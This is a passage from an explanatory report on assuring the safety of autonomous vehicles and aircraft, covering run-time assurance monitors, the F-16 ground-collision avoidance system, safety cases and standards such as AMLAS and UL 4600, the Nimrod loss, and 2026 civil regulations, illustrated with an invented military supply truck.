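These were mixed live and virtual tests, with a real aircraft and a real missile but no real target. They can show that the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly and that the aircraft carries out its operator's commands, but not whether the aircraft's sensors would tell an enemy jet from a friendly one.

Operational users became involved early. An Air Force experimental unit flew the YFQ-44A in an exercise in April (U.S. Air Force, *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise*, 2026). In October, an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit for the first time (Trevithick, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*, 2026). In November, several of the aircraft flew in formation and practised long-range air combat using Shield AI software (Stassis, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, 2026).

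Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that, by 3 December 2026, two YFQ-42 and two YFQ-44 drones had flown from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. The Air Force wants at least 500 of these drones by 2032. Because the exercise puts many aircraft in the air at once, testers can look for problems that appear only when systems operate together, such as a pilot losing track of what the drones are doing while busy with other aircraft.

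## Can a safety monitor cover what was never proved or tested?

The supply truck will meet situations that nobody tried, however well testers choose their runs. Run-time assurance deals with these while the truck is driving. A simple, well-checked monitor watches the complex neural network that controls the truck, and switches to a fallback when the truck nears a danger limit. Engineers then need their strongest evidence for the monitor and fallback rather than for the neural network.

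### How the monitor takes over

In the truck, the complex controller is the network together with the software that acts on its output. The fallback is full braking in a straight line. Several times a second, the truck's computer goes through these steps:

1. The controller proposes a command, such as "continue at 10 metres per second".
2. The monitor measures the truck's speed and the distance to whatever is ahead. It works out whether full braking could still stop the truck in time if the truck obeyed the command until the next check.
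3. If it could, a switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. If it could not, the switch ignores the controller and applies the brakes.
5. The fallback stays in charge until a release condition is met, such as a clear road or permission from the soldier in the control room.

The monitor has to act well before a collision. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no action can prevent the crash. They therefore count a state as safe only if some available action will keep the system out of danger from then on. If the truck starts in a safe state and the monitor passes only commands that lead to another safe state, the truck stays safe whatever the network outputs.

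This argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so it still holds after retraining, which would invalidate a proof about the network itself. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, because a truck whose network kept driving at people would be braking constantly.

If the monitor hands back control as soon as the danger passes, the controller may immediately drive the truck back to the limit, making it jerk between braking and accelerating. Designers can prevent this by keeping the fallback active for longer, or by gradually adjusting the controller's commands as the truck nears the limit. The second method is smoother but usually needs more computing power.

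### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The Simplex architecture is the version with a single switch and a trusted backup controller. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and others on upgrading control software safely while it runs. Sha applied the idea to aerospace in 2001 and described it as "using simplicity to control complexity". Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, treat Simplex as one form of run-time assurance, since a monitor can also respond without handing over control.

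In another design, the computer works out a complete stopping manoeuvre before each move and checks it against the danger limit, so the backup need not be a controller that engineers have verified in advance. If the check fails, the truck carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed.

In 2017 the standards body ASTM published F3269, a standard for bounding the behaviour of uncrewed aircraft with complex software. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the second edition as it stood in draft. That draft adds an input manager to the monitor, switch and fallback (which it calls a recovery function). The input manager checks sensor data before the monitor uses them. All these parts must meet the level of assurance that the complex software would otherwise have needed. Under that rule, a cheap, lightly tested monitor would not be acceptable if a fault in the truck's driving software could kill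 someone.

The draft also requires a monitor that can detect the complex software's misbehaviour, and a fallback that can keep the system safe, for every condition in which the software is to operate. Designers must fill any gap in this coverage or forbid operation in those conditions. If the truck's monitor used a laser scanner that did not work in thick fog, the truck would have to stay in its bay during such fog, even if its network drove well in it.

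In return, manufacturers could use parts that they cannot certify in the usual way, such as car components whose makers never produced the paperwork that aviation requires. They could also update the complex software with little or no change to the certification. One of the standard's examples is a German cargo drone whose monitor ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it cannot reach a town. In another, a learning autopilot has an automatic fallback, and the human pilot is the second fallback.

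### The truck's braking monitor

The truck's monitor needs a rule for when to brake. If the truck travels at speed v, the brakes take effect after a delay τ, and the truck then slows at a rate a, it needs a distance of

d = vτ + v² / (2a)

Fully loaded, the truck slows at 4 m/s² on dry ground and 2 m/s² on wet ground. The delay is half a second, and the speed is 10 metres per second:

| Surface | Distance during the delay | Distance while braking | Total |
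|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5 m | 12.5 m | 17.5 m |
| Wet | 5 m | 25 m | 30 m |

A monitor whose designers assumed a dry road lets the network drive until a person is 17.5 metres ahead. In the rain, the truck travels 5 metres before its brakes take effect, which leaves 12.5 metres for braking. It hits the person at √(100 − 2 × 2 × 12.5), or about 7.1 metres per second (25 kilometres per hour), even though the monitor worked as designed.

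The 17.5-metre figure depends on other assumptions. If the controller is accelerating the truck at 1 m/s² when the monitor intervenes, and continues to do so during the delay, the truck needs 18.9 metres to stop. If the person is walking towards the truck at 1.5 m/s, they cover 4.5 metres in the three seconds the truck takes to stop, so the monitor has to act at 22 metres.

Designers could set the monitor to assume wet ground all year. The truck would then stop safely in either condition, but on dry days it would brake for people 30 metres away, when 17.5 metres would be enough. They could instead measure the road's grip, which adds a sensor that may fail, or limit the truck to 7.4 metres per second in the rain so that it can still stop within 17.5 metres. For a peacetime depot, the speed limit seems the best choice, because it adds only a few minutes to each delivery and needs only a reliable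 way to tell that the road is wet. None of these settings would cover ice, where the truck would need 55 metres to stop from full speed if it slowed at only 1 m/s².

### The F-16 system that avoids the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) monitors a human pilot instead of a neural network. Pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, or fly into the ground without realising how low they are. Fabara (2012) reported 34 US Air Force F-16 accidents of this kind between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

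Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began its recovery manoeuvre at that moment. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain, plus a safety margin. When the predicted path touches the margin, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

A needless pull-up can endanger a pilot, so the designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that putting collision prevention last looks odd, but say the order was critical to the system's acceptance. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. It gives no protection during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

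In a 1995 study of what counts as interference, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, but the limit leaves only a thin margin. In May 2016, an F-16 whose student pilot had passed out fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds, a rate of at least 1,350 feet (410 metres) every 1.5 seconds. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, while the instructor was shouting over the radio for the student to pull up.

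The system took decades to reach the squadrons. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, it worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an accident analysis. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the analysis in 2003 and found that it lacked the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots reacting too late or being incapacitated, rather than from combat or mechanical faults.

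Testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If the pull-ups were independent, that rules out a failure rate above about one in 560 in the conditions tested, at 95 per cent confidence. The Air Force began fielding the system on F-16s in 2014. Air Force Magazine reported that the system's first save pulled a jet out of a steep strafing attack just over 500 feet (150 metres) above the ground.

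Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved since then. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page has a date, so the difference may be a single later save. The totals are plausible, since ground collisions had been killing nearly two people a year in F-16s. But some of the pilots might have survived without the system. The Air Force told Popular Science that two pilots who passed out in 2020 came round during the pull-up and helped to recover their aircraft.

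A count of saves also leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL estimates that ground collisions cause 75 per cent of F-16 deaths and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of them. To check the 98 per cent figure, analysts would need to know how many equipped aircraft still hit the ground. The services evidently consider the record good enough. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and the US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

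### How a monitor reduces the testing needed

A monitor's great practical advantage is that testers can trigger it on purpose, as the 1,670 pull-ups show. Without a monitor, the truck needed 3.0 million failure-free hours to show that it had no more than one serious failure per million hours. When a monitor is present, a serious failure occurs only if the controller creates a danger and the monitor fails to prevent the harm.

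If the controller creates a danger once per 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one danger in 1,000, a serious failure occurs once per million hours. One truck could test both figures within a year, because about 3,000 hours of driving without a danger would support the first at 95 per cent confidence, and about 3,000 staged emergencies without a miss would support the second.

The calculation works only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the controller fails than at other times. Suppose 5 per cent of the dangers arise in heavy rain, when the monitor misses half of them because the road is slippery. It then misses about 2.6 per cent of all dangers, and the truck has a serious failure about every 39,000 hours, 26 times the permitted rate. Testers who staged all 3,000 emergencies on dry concrete would not detect this higher failure rate.

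A monitor also makes the rest of the testing safer. The Department of Defense notes that it lets testers explore a system's behaviour more aggressively, as it did with the AI agents that flew the X-62A. But the department lists extra software, computing load and verification work among the drawbacks. Hobbs and colleagues advise against a monitor where a simple controller would do the job, because every added part can fail or give an attacker a way in.

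### What a monitor cannot check

Auto GCAS solves an unusually easy problem. The terrain is fixed and mapped, the danger can be measured as a single distance, and climbing is nearly always the safer choice when a crash is imminent. Few autonomous systems have all three advantages.

A monitor needs a way of sensing that does not make the same mistakes as the controller. If the truck's monitor used the controller's network to find people, it would miss the same kneeling mechanic. A laser scanner that measures the distance to any solid object avoids this, but a monitor that relies on it will also stop the truck for an empty cardboard box.

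Even perfect sensing can't reveal someone who is out of sight. If a mechanic steps out from behind a trailer 8 metres ahead, the truck still hits him at 8.7 metres per second, even though the monitor reacts at once. To stop in time on dry ground, the truck must pass the trailer at no more than about 6.2 metres per second. A monitor can enforce that speed limit, but only if its designers considered that someone might be hidden behind a trailer.

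The Department of Defense says that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. The truck's boundary already involves speed, distance, grip, load and the movement of people. Some researchers consider run-time checks unavoidable because complete proof at the design stage is intractable, but Chance and colleagues consider it an open question how such a check should decide whether behaviour is correct.

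The fallback has to be safe as well. For the Cruise taxi in San Francisco, pulling over was dangerous. A truck can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its fallback might be to circle in clear air. Even for a truck, stopping is usually safe on a depot road but not on a railway crossing. Under fire, stopping could leave the truck and the vehicles behind it as stationary targets.

Designers can provide several fallbacks, such as stopping, reversing or driving on slowly, and the draft of F3269 requires a clear order of priority among them. But the monitor would have to detect that the truck was under fire before it could select one. A commander would also have to decide in advance how much risk to a person in the road is acceptable to save the convoy, because sensor readings cannot determine that.

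Weapons are harder to monitor because no simple check can establish that a target is lawful. A monitor can keep a weapon from firing outside a mapped area, after a set time or at a listed hospital. But the law of armed conflict also protects civilians and soldiers who surrender, and it forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A soldier who has just surrendered may be in the same place, in the same uniform, as a minute earlier. Holding fire is not always a safe fallback either, since a Patriot crew that holds fire when a real missile is coming towards it could be hit.

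### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors check the network's input instead of the vehicle's path. They score how much each image differs from the training data and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The score may come from the network's confidence, or from comparing its internal response to the image with its responses to training images.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a system that was trained only on afternoon data and then run at noon, a condition its training had not covered. A monitor predicted how far the system would stray from its path, and slowed or halted it to keep it safe. The design uses several different monitors and is meant to avoid needless stops.

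Detectors can miss unfamiliar images or raise false alarms about familiar ones. Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) ran a widely used benchmark experiment in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. They took a network trained on small images of animals and vehicles and showed it images from another collection. With the threshold set so that 5 per cent of familiar images caused a false alarm, the standard method of the time missed 34.7 per cent of the unfamiliar images, while their method missed 4.3 per cent.

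That is a large improvement, but the rates probably would not carry over to the truck. A familiar mechanic in an unfamiliar rain cape may be harder to flag than a picture from a different collection. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is also far too high, because a truck that checks ten images a second would average one false alarm every two seconds. The truck could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but a puddle that causes one false alarm may cause the next ten, and waiting uses up stopping distance.

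False alarms can outnumber real ones even if the detector judges whole runs instead of single images. In this invented example, 10 of 1,000 runs include something truly unfamiliar, and the truck stops whenever the alarm sounds:

| Detector setting | Unfamiliar runs caught | Unfamiliar runs missed | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: catches 90%, false alarms on 5% of familiar runs | 9 | 1 | about 50 |
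| Strict: catches 60%, false alarms on 1% of familiar runs | 6 | 4 | about 10 |

With the sensitive setting, about five stops in six are needless. These stops delay deliveries, and on a public road a car behind may hit the truck. The strict setting avoids most of them but misses four times as many unfamiliar runs. If the truck slowed down at the first alarm and stopped only if the alarm continued, the battalion could probably tolerate the sensitive setting.

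The network can get an unfamiliar image right and a familiar one wrong. For example, it may recognise a mechanic in a bright new uniform, yet miss one who kneels beside the same trailer every day. Testers therefore have to measure how many of the network's dangerous mistakes the detector catches, as well as how many unfamiliar images it flags.

The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on how much harm each one does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with a lift door, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because a false alarm delays the lift by only a few seconds. On the F-16, one pilot told researchers, a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off and lose its protection.

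## How does evidence become a case that a regulator can accept?

Suppose the supply truck's developer has a proof about its braking, thousands of hours of driving logs and the results of thousands of staged emergencies. If the developer sent only these files to the road authority, officials could not tell which result supports which conclusion, or whether anything important was missing. An assurance case turns the files into an argument that officials can check. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

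### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the idea to the 1970s, when safety cases first had to explain how a system's design and tests combine to make it safe. In the 1990s engineers began to arrange that explanation as a tree, with the main claim at the top supported by narrower claims, and the narrowest claims supported by evidence.

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the loaded truck stops within 30 metres on wet ground". Evidence is a record of something observed or proved, such as the results of brake tests. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it usually needs assumptions, for example that the tyres on the test truck were as worn as those on the trucks in service.

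A defeater is a doubt that could overturn part of the case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. A test in which the truck took 35 metres to stop would rebut the claim that it stops within 30. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim. If the testers had forgotten to load the truck, their results would be weak evidence about a loaded one, even though it might still stop within 30 metres.

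### A short case for the truck

Nobody can show that the truck will never strike a person on its route, so the developer needs a claim that evidence could support, such as that the truck will strike a person at most once per million hours of driving within its operating envelope. The envelope excludes ice and thick fog, and limits the truck to 10 metres per second on dry ground and 7.4 on wet.

The argument multiplies two rates that testers can measure: one danger per 1,000 hours from the driving software, and one failure per 1,000 dangers by the laser-scanner monitor. All the evidence in this example is invented:

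| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The driving software puts a person in danger at most once per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours on the route without such a danger | The developer has since retrained the network |
| 2. The monitor fails to brake in at most one danger in 1,000 | 3,000 staged emergencies without a failure, using dummies that stand, walk and kneel | A wet rain cape reflects less laser light than a dummy |
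| 3. The monitor is no more likely to fail when the driving software fails (weakest link) | The monitor has its own scanner, and 60 of the staged emergencies took place in heavy rain | Heavy rain blinds the camera and the scanner together |
| 4. If the monitor reacts to a person 27 metres ahead, the truck stops in time | A mathematical proof, and brake tests with a full load | The brake pads wear down |
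| 5. Where someone could step out closer than that, the truck drives slowly enough to stop | A survey of the route, with a speed limit at each blind spot | Someone parks a trailer in a new place |
| 6. There is no other way for the truck to strike a person | A study of possible hazards by engineers and depot mechanics | A parked truck rolls downhill |

The 27 metres in claim 4 allow for the braking delay, software that is still accelerating the truck, and a person walking towards it. Together these bring the distance needed to 23.6 metres on dry ground and 26.1 metres on wet.

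Claim 3 is the weakest part of the case because 60 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Suppose 5 per cent of dangers arise in heavy rain, and the monitor fails in 5 per cent of those but in only one in 1,000 of the rest. The truck would then strike someone about once every 290,000 hours, which is more than three times the permitted rate. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise against assuming that failures are independent and recommend measuring how far they coincide. To do that here, the developer would need about 3,000 staged emergencies in heavy rain.

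Claim 6 is easy to forget because the multiplication at the top of the case does not include accidents that happen while the driving software is switched off, such as a parked truck rolling onto a mechanic. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a claim a side condition and want it to have its own evidence.

A case that is sound for the depot may fail elsewhere. On the public road, a child might run towards the truck at 4 metres per second, and the truck would then need about 31 metres to stop on dry ground, even though the truck had not changed. The workshop report *Assured Autonomy* says that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context and should adapt as that context changes.

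### AMLAS: a case for the learned part

Claim 1 depends largely on the network that detects people. Researchers at the University of York developed a method for building the part of a safety case that covers such a network. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Safety engineers work out what the network must do for the whole vehicle to be safe.
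2. They and the developers turn this into requirements that someone can measure.
3. The developers specify and collect the data.
4. They train the network and test it themselves.
5. People independent of the developers verify it on data the developers have never seen.
6. Engineers install the network in the vehicle and test the two together.

At each stage the developer fills in a template argument and attaches the evidence. The full process produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). The paper applies the process to the pedestrian detector of an emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator.

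The second stage turns a vague aim into testable requirements. Hawkins and colleagues begin with a car that must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. One requirement they derive is that the box the network draws around a pedestrian be at most 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would fit. Others are that the network detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 (an illustrative figure) and that it detect them in any pose. The pose requirement would have required the truck's developer to test kneeling mechanics.

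Developers have to show that their data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate a lack of balance with a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6 per cent of the training data came from male patients. The labels must be accurate too. In one study of eye scans, a model made 30 per cent fewer errors after three specialists settled its labels by discussion rather than by majority vote.

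The method requires separate data for development, for the developers' own tests and for verification. If developers could see the verification images, they might fix the network's mistakes on those images without making it better at detecting people in general.

AMLAS covers only the network and leaves the rest of the vehicle to the wider safety case. It assumes that the safety engineers gave the network the right task. It applies mainly to networks that finish learning before delivery, as the truck's does, and it is only guidance. Verification must be independent of development, which may mean using another team or another organisation, depending on how critical the network is.

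### UL 4600: a standard for the whole vehicle

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for judging the safety case of an autonomous product that operates without human supervision. It first appeared in 2020, and the third edition added examples for trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Developers have to make the safety case themselves, and the standard gives them long lists of topics to consider without prescribing a technology or a set of tests. The scope text on GlobalSpec describes these requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and instructs design teams to add topics of their own.

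Some of the evidence is compulsory. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined the version put to the committee's vote, found that a claim about perception had to include at least the rate of missed objects and the rate of ghost objects. Developers must also keep checking the case once the vehicle is in service. They do so with indicators that show when a claim may no longer hold, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). For claim 1, the developer could count how often the monitor has to prevent the driving software from harming someone. If the claim were true, the chance of five or more such interventions in 1,000 hours would be only about 0.4 per cent, so five in that time should prompt the developer to reopen the case.

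*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the standard leaves much to whoever writes the case, including what "safe" means. The truck's developer could propose one strike per 100,000 hours, and a reviewer would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard, last updated in 2021, describes the review process. Experts on the development team assess the technical substance of the case. An independent assessor then audits it, mainly to check that it is complete and that its parts connect. This assessor may work for the same company. The company need not show the case to anyone outside. The assessment report states how far the company has met the standard, without revealing the case's contents.

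Those terms protect trade secrets and probably lead more companies to use the standard. But a road authority that received only the assessment report would not learn that claim 3 is based on 60 trials.

### The loss of the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The year before, BAE Systems, which supported the aircraft, had completed the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

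Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had most likely leaked and ignited on a very hot air pipe. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It rated a fire in that part of the aircraft improbable, although the fleet had regular fuel leaks. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified".

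In his view, the underlying fault was a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people who wrote the case were therefore documenting a conclusion they already held. The flight record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the Air Force had added in-flight refuelling in the 1980s, and earlier flights could not show whether refuelling was safe.

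Safety papers, including *CoDefeater* (2024), often use the Nimrod as an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. An assurance case seems to encourage this bias, because its author starts from the conclusion that the system is safe, looks for evidence to support it, and usually works for the company that wants to sell the system. The truck's developer would be in the same position, and a manager who had watched 3,000 uneventful hours of driving might sincerely regard the rain trials as a formality.

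Still, finding one badly made safety case doesn't show that well-made ones don't work. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would start by looking for danger.

### Would independent review have helped?

External reviewers have less reason than the developer to want the system to pass. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that competent and diligent external reviewers are a good defence against confirmation bias, but note that these reviewers usually become involved near the end of development. By then the developer has built the truck, and a reviewer's request for 3,000 trials in heavy rain would cause a long delay.

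QinetiQ was nominally the Nimrod's independent reviewer, but according to Haddon-Cave it did not read BAE Systems' reports or otherwise check its work. Independence is worth little unless reviewers have the time and expertise to examine the evidence and the authority to reject the case. The road authority has that power over the truck's use of the public road, but an assessor employed by the developer may not have it.

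### Searching for defeaters

Authors can also look for defeaters themselves and record what they find. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that they often struggle to do this systematically because many assumptions are implicit, and that the search can become superficial without a method. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes a case author's own bias among the defeaters to look for, which is sensible but hard for a biased author to apply. *CoDefeater* explored using language models to suggest defeaters, with two example cases. That could produce a long list with little effort, but engineers would still have to decide which defeaters matter.

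In their Assurance 2.0 method, Bloomfield and Rushby build the search into the structure of the case. They ask authors to make every step of the argument deductive where possible, meaning that if the narrower claims are true, the broader one must be. "The truck passed its tests, so it is safe" is not deductive. To make it so, the author would have to add claims about what the tests covered, which would give a reviewer specific claims to challenge.

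They also test whether evidence can tell a true claim from a false one. One measure they recommend is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is near 1 for strong evidence and 0 for worthless evidence. Suppose the claim is that the truck's monitor fails in no more than one danger in 1,000 in heavy rain:

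| Evidence | If the claim is false, the monitor fails in rain | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2,940 successes in other weather | At any rate | 0 |
| 60 successes in heavy rain | 5% of the time | 0.91 |
| 60 successes in heavy rain | 1% of the time | 0.27 |

The 2,940 successes are equally likely whether or not the monitor works in heavy rain, so they are not evidence that it does. The 60 rain trials are good evidence that the monitor is not terrible in rain, but poor evidence that it is better than mediocre. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough judgments such as "high" or "low" to numbers, and even a rough judgment would show that the 2,940 successes reveal nothing about heavy rain.

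Another of their proposals is a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe. That team has an easier job, because a single strong defeater is enough. For the truck, the team might find in the depot's weather records that it rains heavily on 40 days a year. If someone had been responsible for arguing that the Nimrod would catch fire, the record of fuel leaks would have been an obvious place to start.

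Under Assurance 2.0, the search for doubts stops when the team writing the case has dealt with every doubt it has found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Nobody can measure how close a team is to that point, and people who believe an aircraft is "safe anyway" will find few doubts credible. Bloomfield and Rushby reported some success in training engineers and in research projects, but said they had yet to evaluate countercases in use. The method is promising, but their paper offers little evidence that it prevents accidents.

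### How confident is the whole case?

If the steps are deductive and the claims independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each claim beneath it. Suppose a reviewer is 99 per cent confident in five of the truck's six claims but only 80 per cent confident in claim 3. Confidence in the top claim is then 0.99⁵ × 0.8, or about 76 per cent. Even if the claims aren't independent, doubt about the top claim is no more than the sum of the doubts about the six claims, here 25 per cent.

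Raising the five strong claims to 99.9 per cent would bring the total to only about 80 per cent, while raising claim 3 to 95 per cent would bring it to 90. The developer should therefore spend its money on trials in heavy rain, even if the proof about braking would be easier to improve.

Regulators should be wary of a single figure for confidence in a case, though. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway that examined 12 earlier proposals for calculating this confidence and found that each could give implausible results. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) records Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that no single measure can capture confidence. They now consider the support for a case, the attempts to defeat it and the doubts that remain.

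### What civil regulators accept in 2026

Fisher and colleagues define certification as a check by an independent body that a system complies with regulations, and describe it as a legal assessment, not a scientific one. A truck could therefore pass and still be dangerous if the regulations overlooked something. The civil rules for learned components differ widely between industries, and some are unfinished. (The army's decision to use the truck inside its own depot falls under military rules.)

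| | Aviation | Road vehicles | Industrial machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | European agency's AI proposal; SAE/EUROCAE standard ED-324/ARP6983 | UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | EU Machinery Regulation; functional-safety standards |
| Legal force | None yet; the standard will be voluntary unless a regulator adopts it | Binding in countries that apply No. 185; each country decides whether to adopt No. 26 | The regulation is binding in the EU; the standards are voluntary |
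| Status in early December 2026 | Both in draft | Adopted in June; No. 185 due in force in January 2027 | Adopted in 2023, to apply from January 2027 |
| Learned components | Special requirements for machine learning | No special test; the vehicle's safety case must cover them | Stricter checks if a self-evolving system performs a safety function |
| Who checks | The aviation authority | An approval authority, or the manufacturer itself in the United States | An outside body for those systems |

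**Aviation.** Inspectors traditionally trace each requirement for an aircraft's software to the lines of code that fulfil it. They cannot do this for a neural network. A conference paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sets out how the agency plans to deal with this. Its main step so far is a proposed set of specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that collaborates with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). An aircraft that flies without human involvement would go beyond both categories. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation.

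The industry's own standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aerospace, formed a joint committee on machine learning in 2019. In August 2025, their slides gave June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Until regulators settle the rules, a manufacturer has to agree with them, project by project, on how to show that a learned part is safe.

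**Road vehicles.** The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum put the same requirements into two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition. The secretary of the working party behind the rules expected them to enter into force in January 2027. UN News (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote. That seems less likely for the 1958 agreement, because new regulations under it normally take around six months to enter into force.

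The rules require a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, calls it the "center of gravity". The manufacturer must argue that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, using simulation and tests on tracks and real roads, and must run a safety management system that internal and external auditors examine. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or more tests. The draft sets no numerical limits. It requires, for example, that the vehicle's driving "shall not cause a collision". According to UN News, the vehicle must also drive at least as well as a competent human, which is a stricter standard than matching the average driver.

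Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service, report safety problems and store driving data that the authorities can retrieve. These duties should make it harder for a company to leave the worst part of a crash out of its report, as Cruise did in 2023.

The UN regulation covers cars and goods vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In countries that apply the regulation, a civilian version of the truck would go to an approval authority, and an inspector could refuse approval until the developer had done its trials in heavy rain. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement decides through its own process what to adopt, and Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not make the text national law. The UN group is already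 planning amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

**Industrial machinery.** The EU's Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) replaces a directive from 2006. As adopted, it applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body authorised by a national government must assess any system with "self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A machine with such a system must also stay within a defined task and space. The wording leaves room for argument about whether these rules cover a frozen network, one that learned its behaviour but no longer changes.

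The technical standards are less helpful. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, advises against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four safety levels. In 2024 the standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a report on AI and functional safety that describes suitable methods but sets no requirements, and they have been working on a more detailed follow-up specification. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues found that most existing standards barely covered autonomy or uncertainty.

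Suppose a civilian warehouse buys a driverless forklift. If a network that keeps learning controls when the forklift stops for people, an outside body has to assess that system. If a conventional laser scanner controls stopping and the network only plans the route, the network is probably not performing a safety function, so the manufacturer may be able to do its own assessment of the forklift. The regulation therefore gives manufacturers a reason to put a simple monitor between the network and the brakes.

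## What must armed forces test before they field a system, and do they test it?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is the best-known American policy on military autonomy. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not unarmed vehicles, mines or cyber weapons, so it would not apply to the unarmed supply truck.

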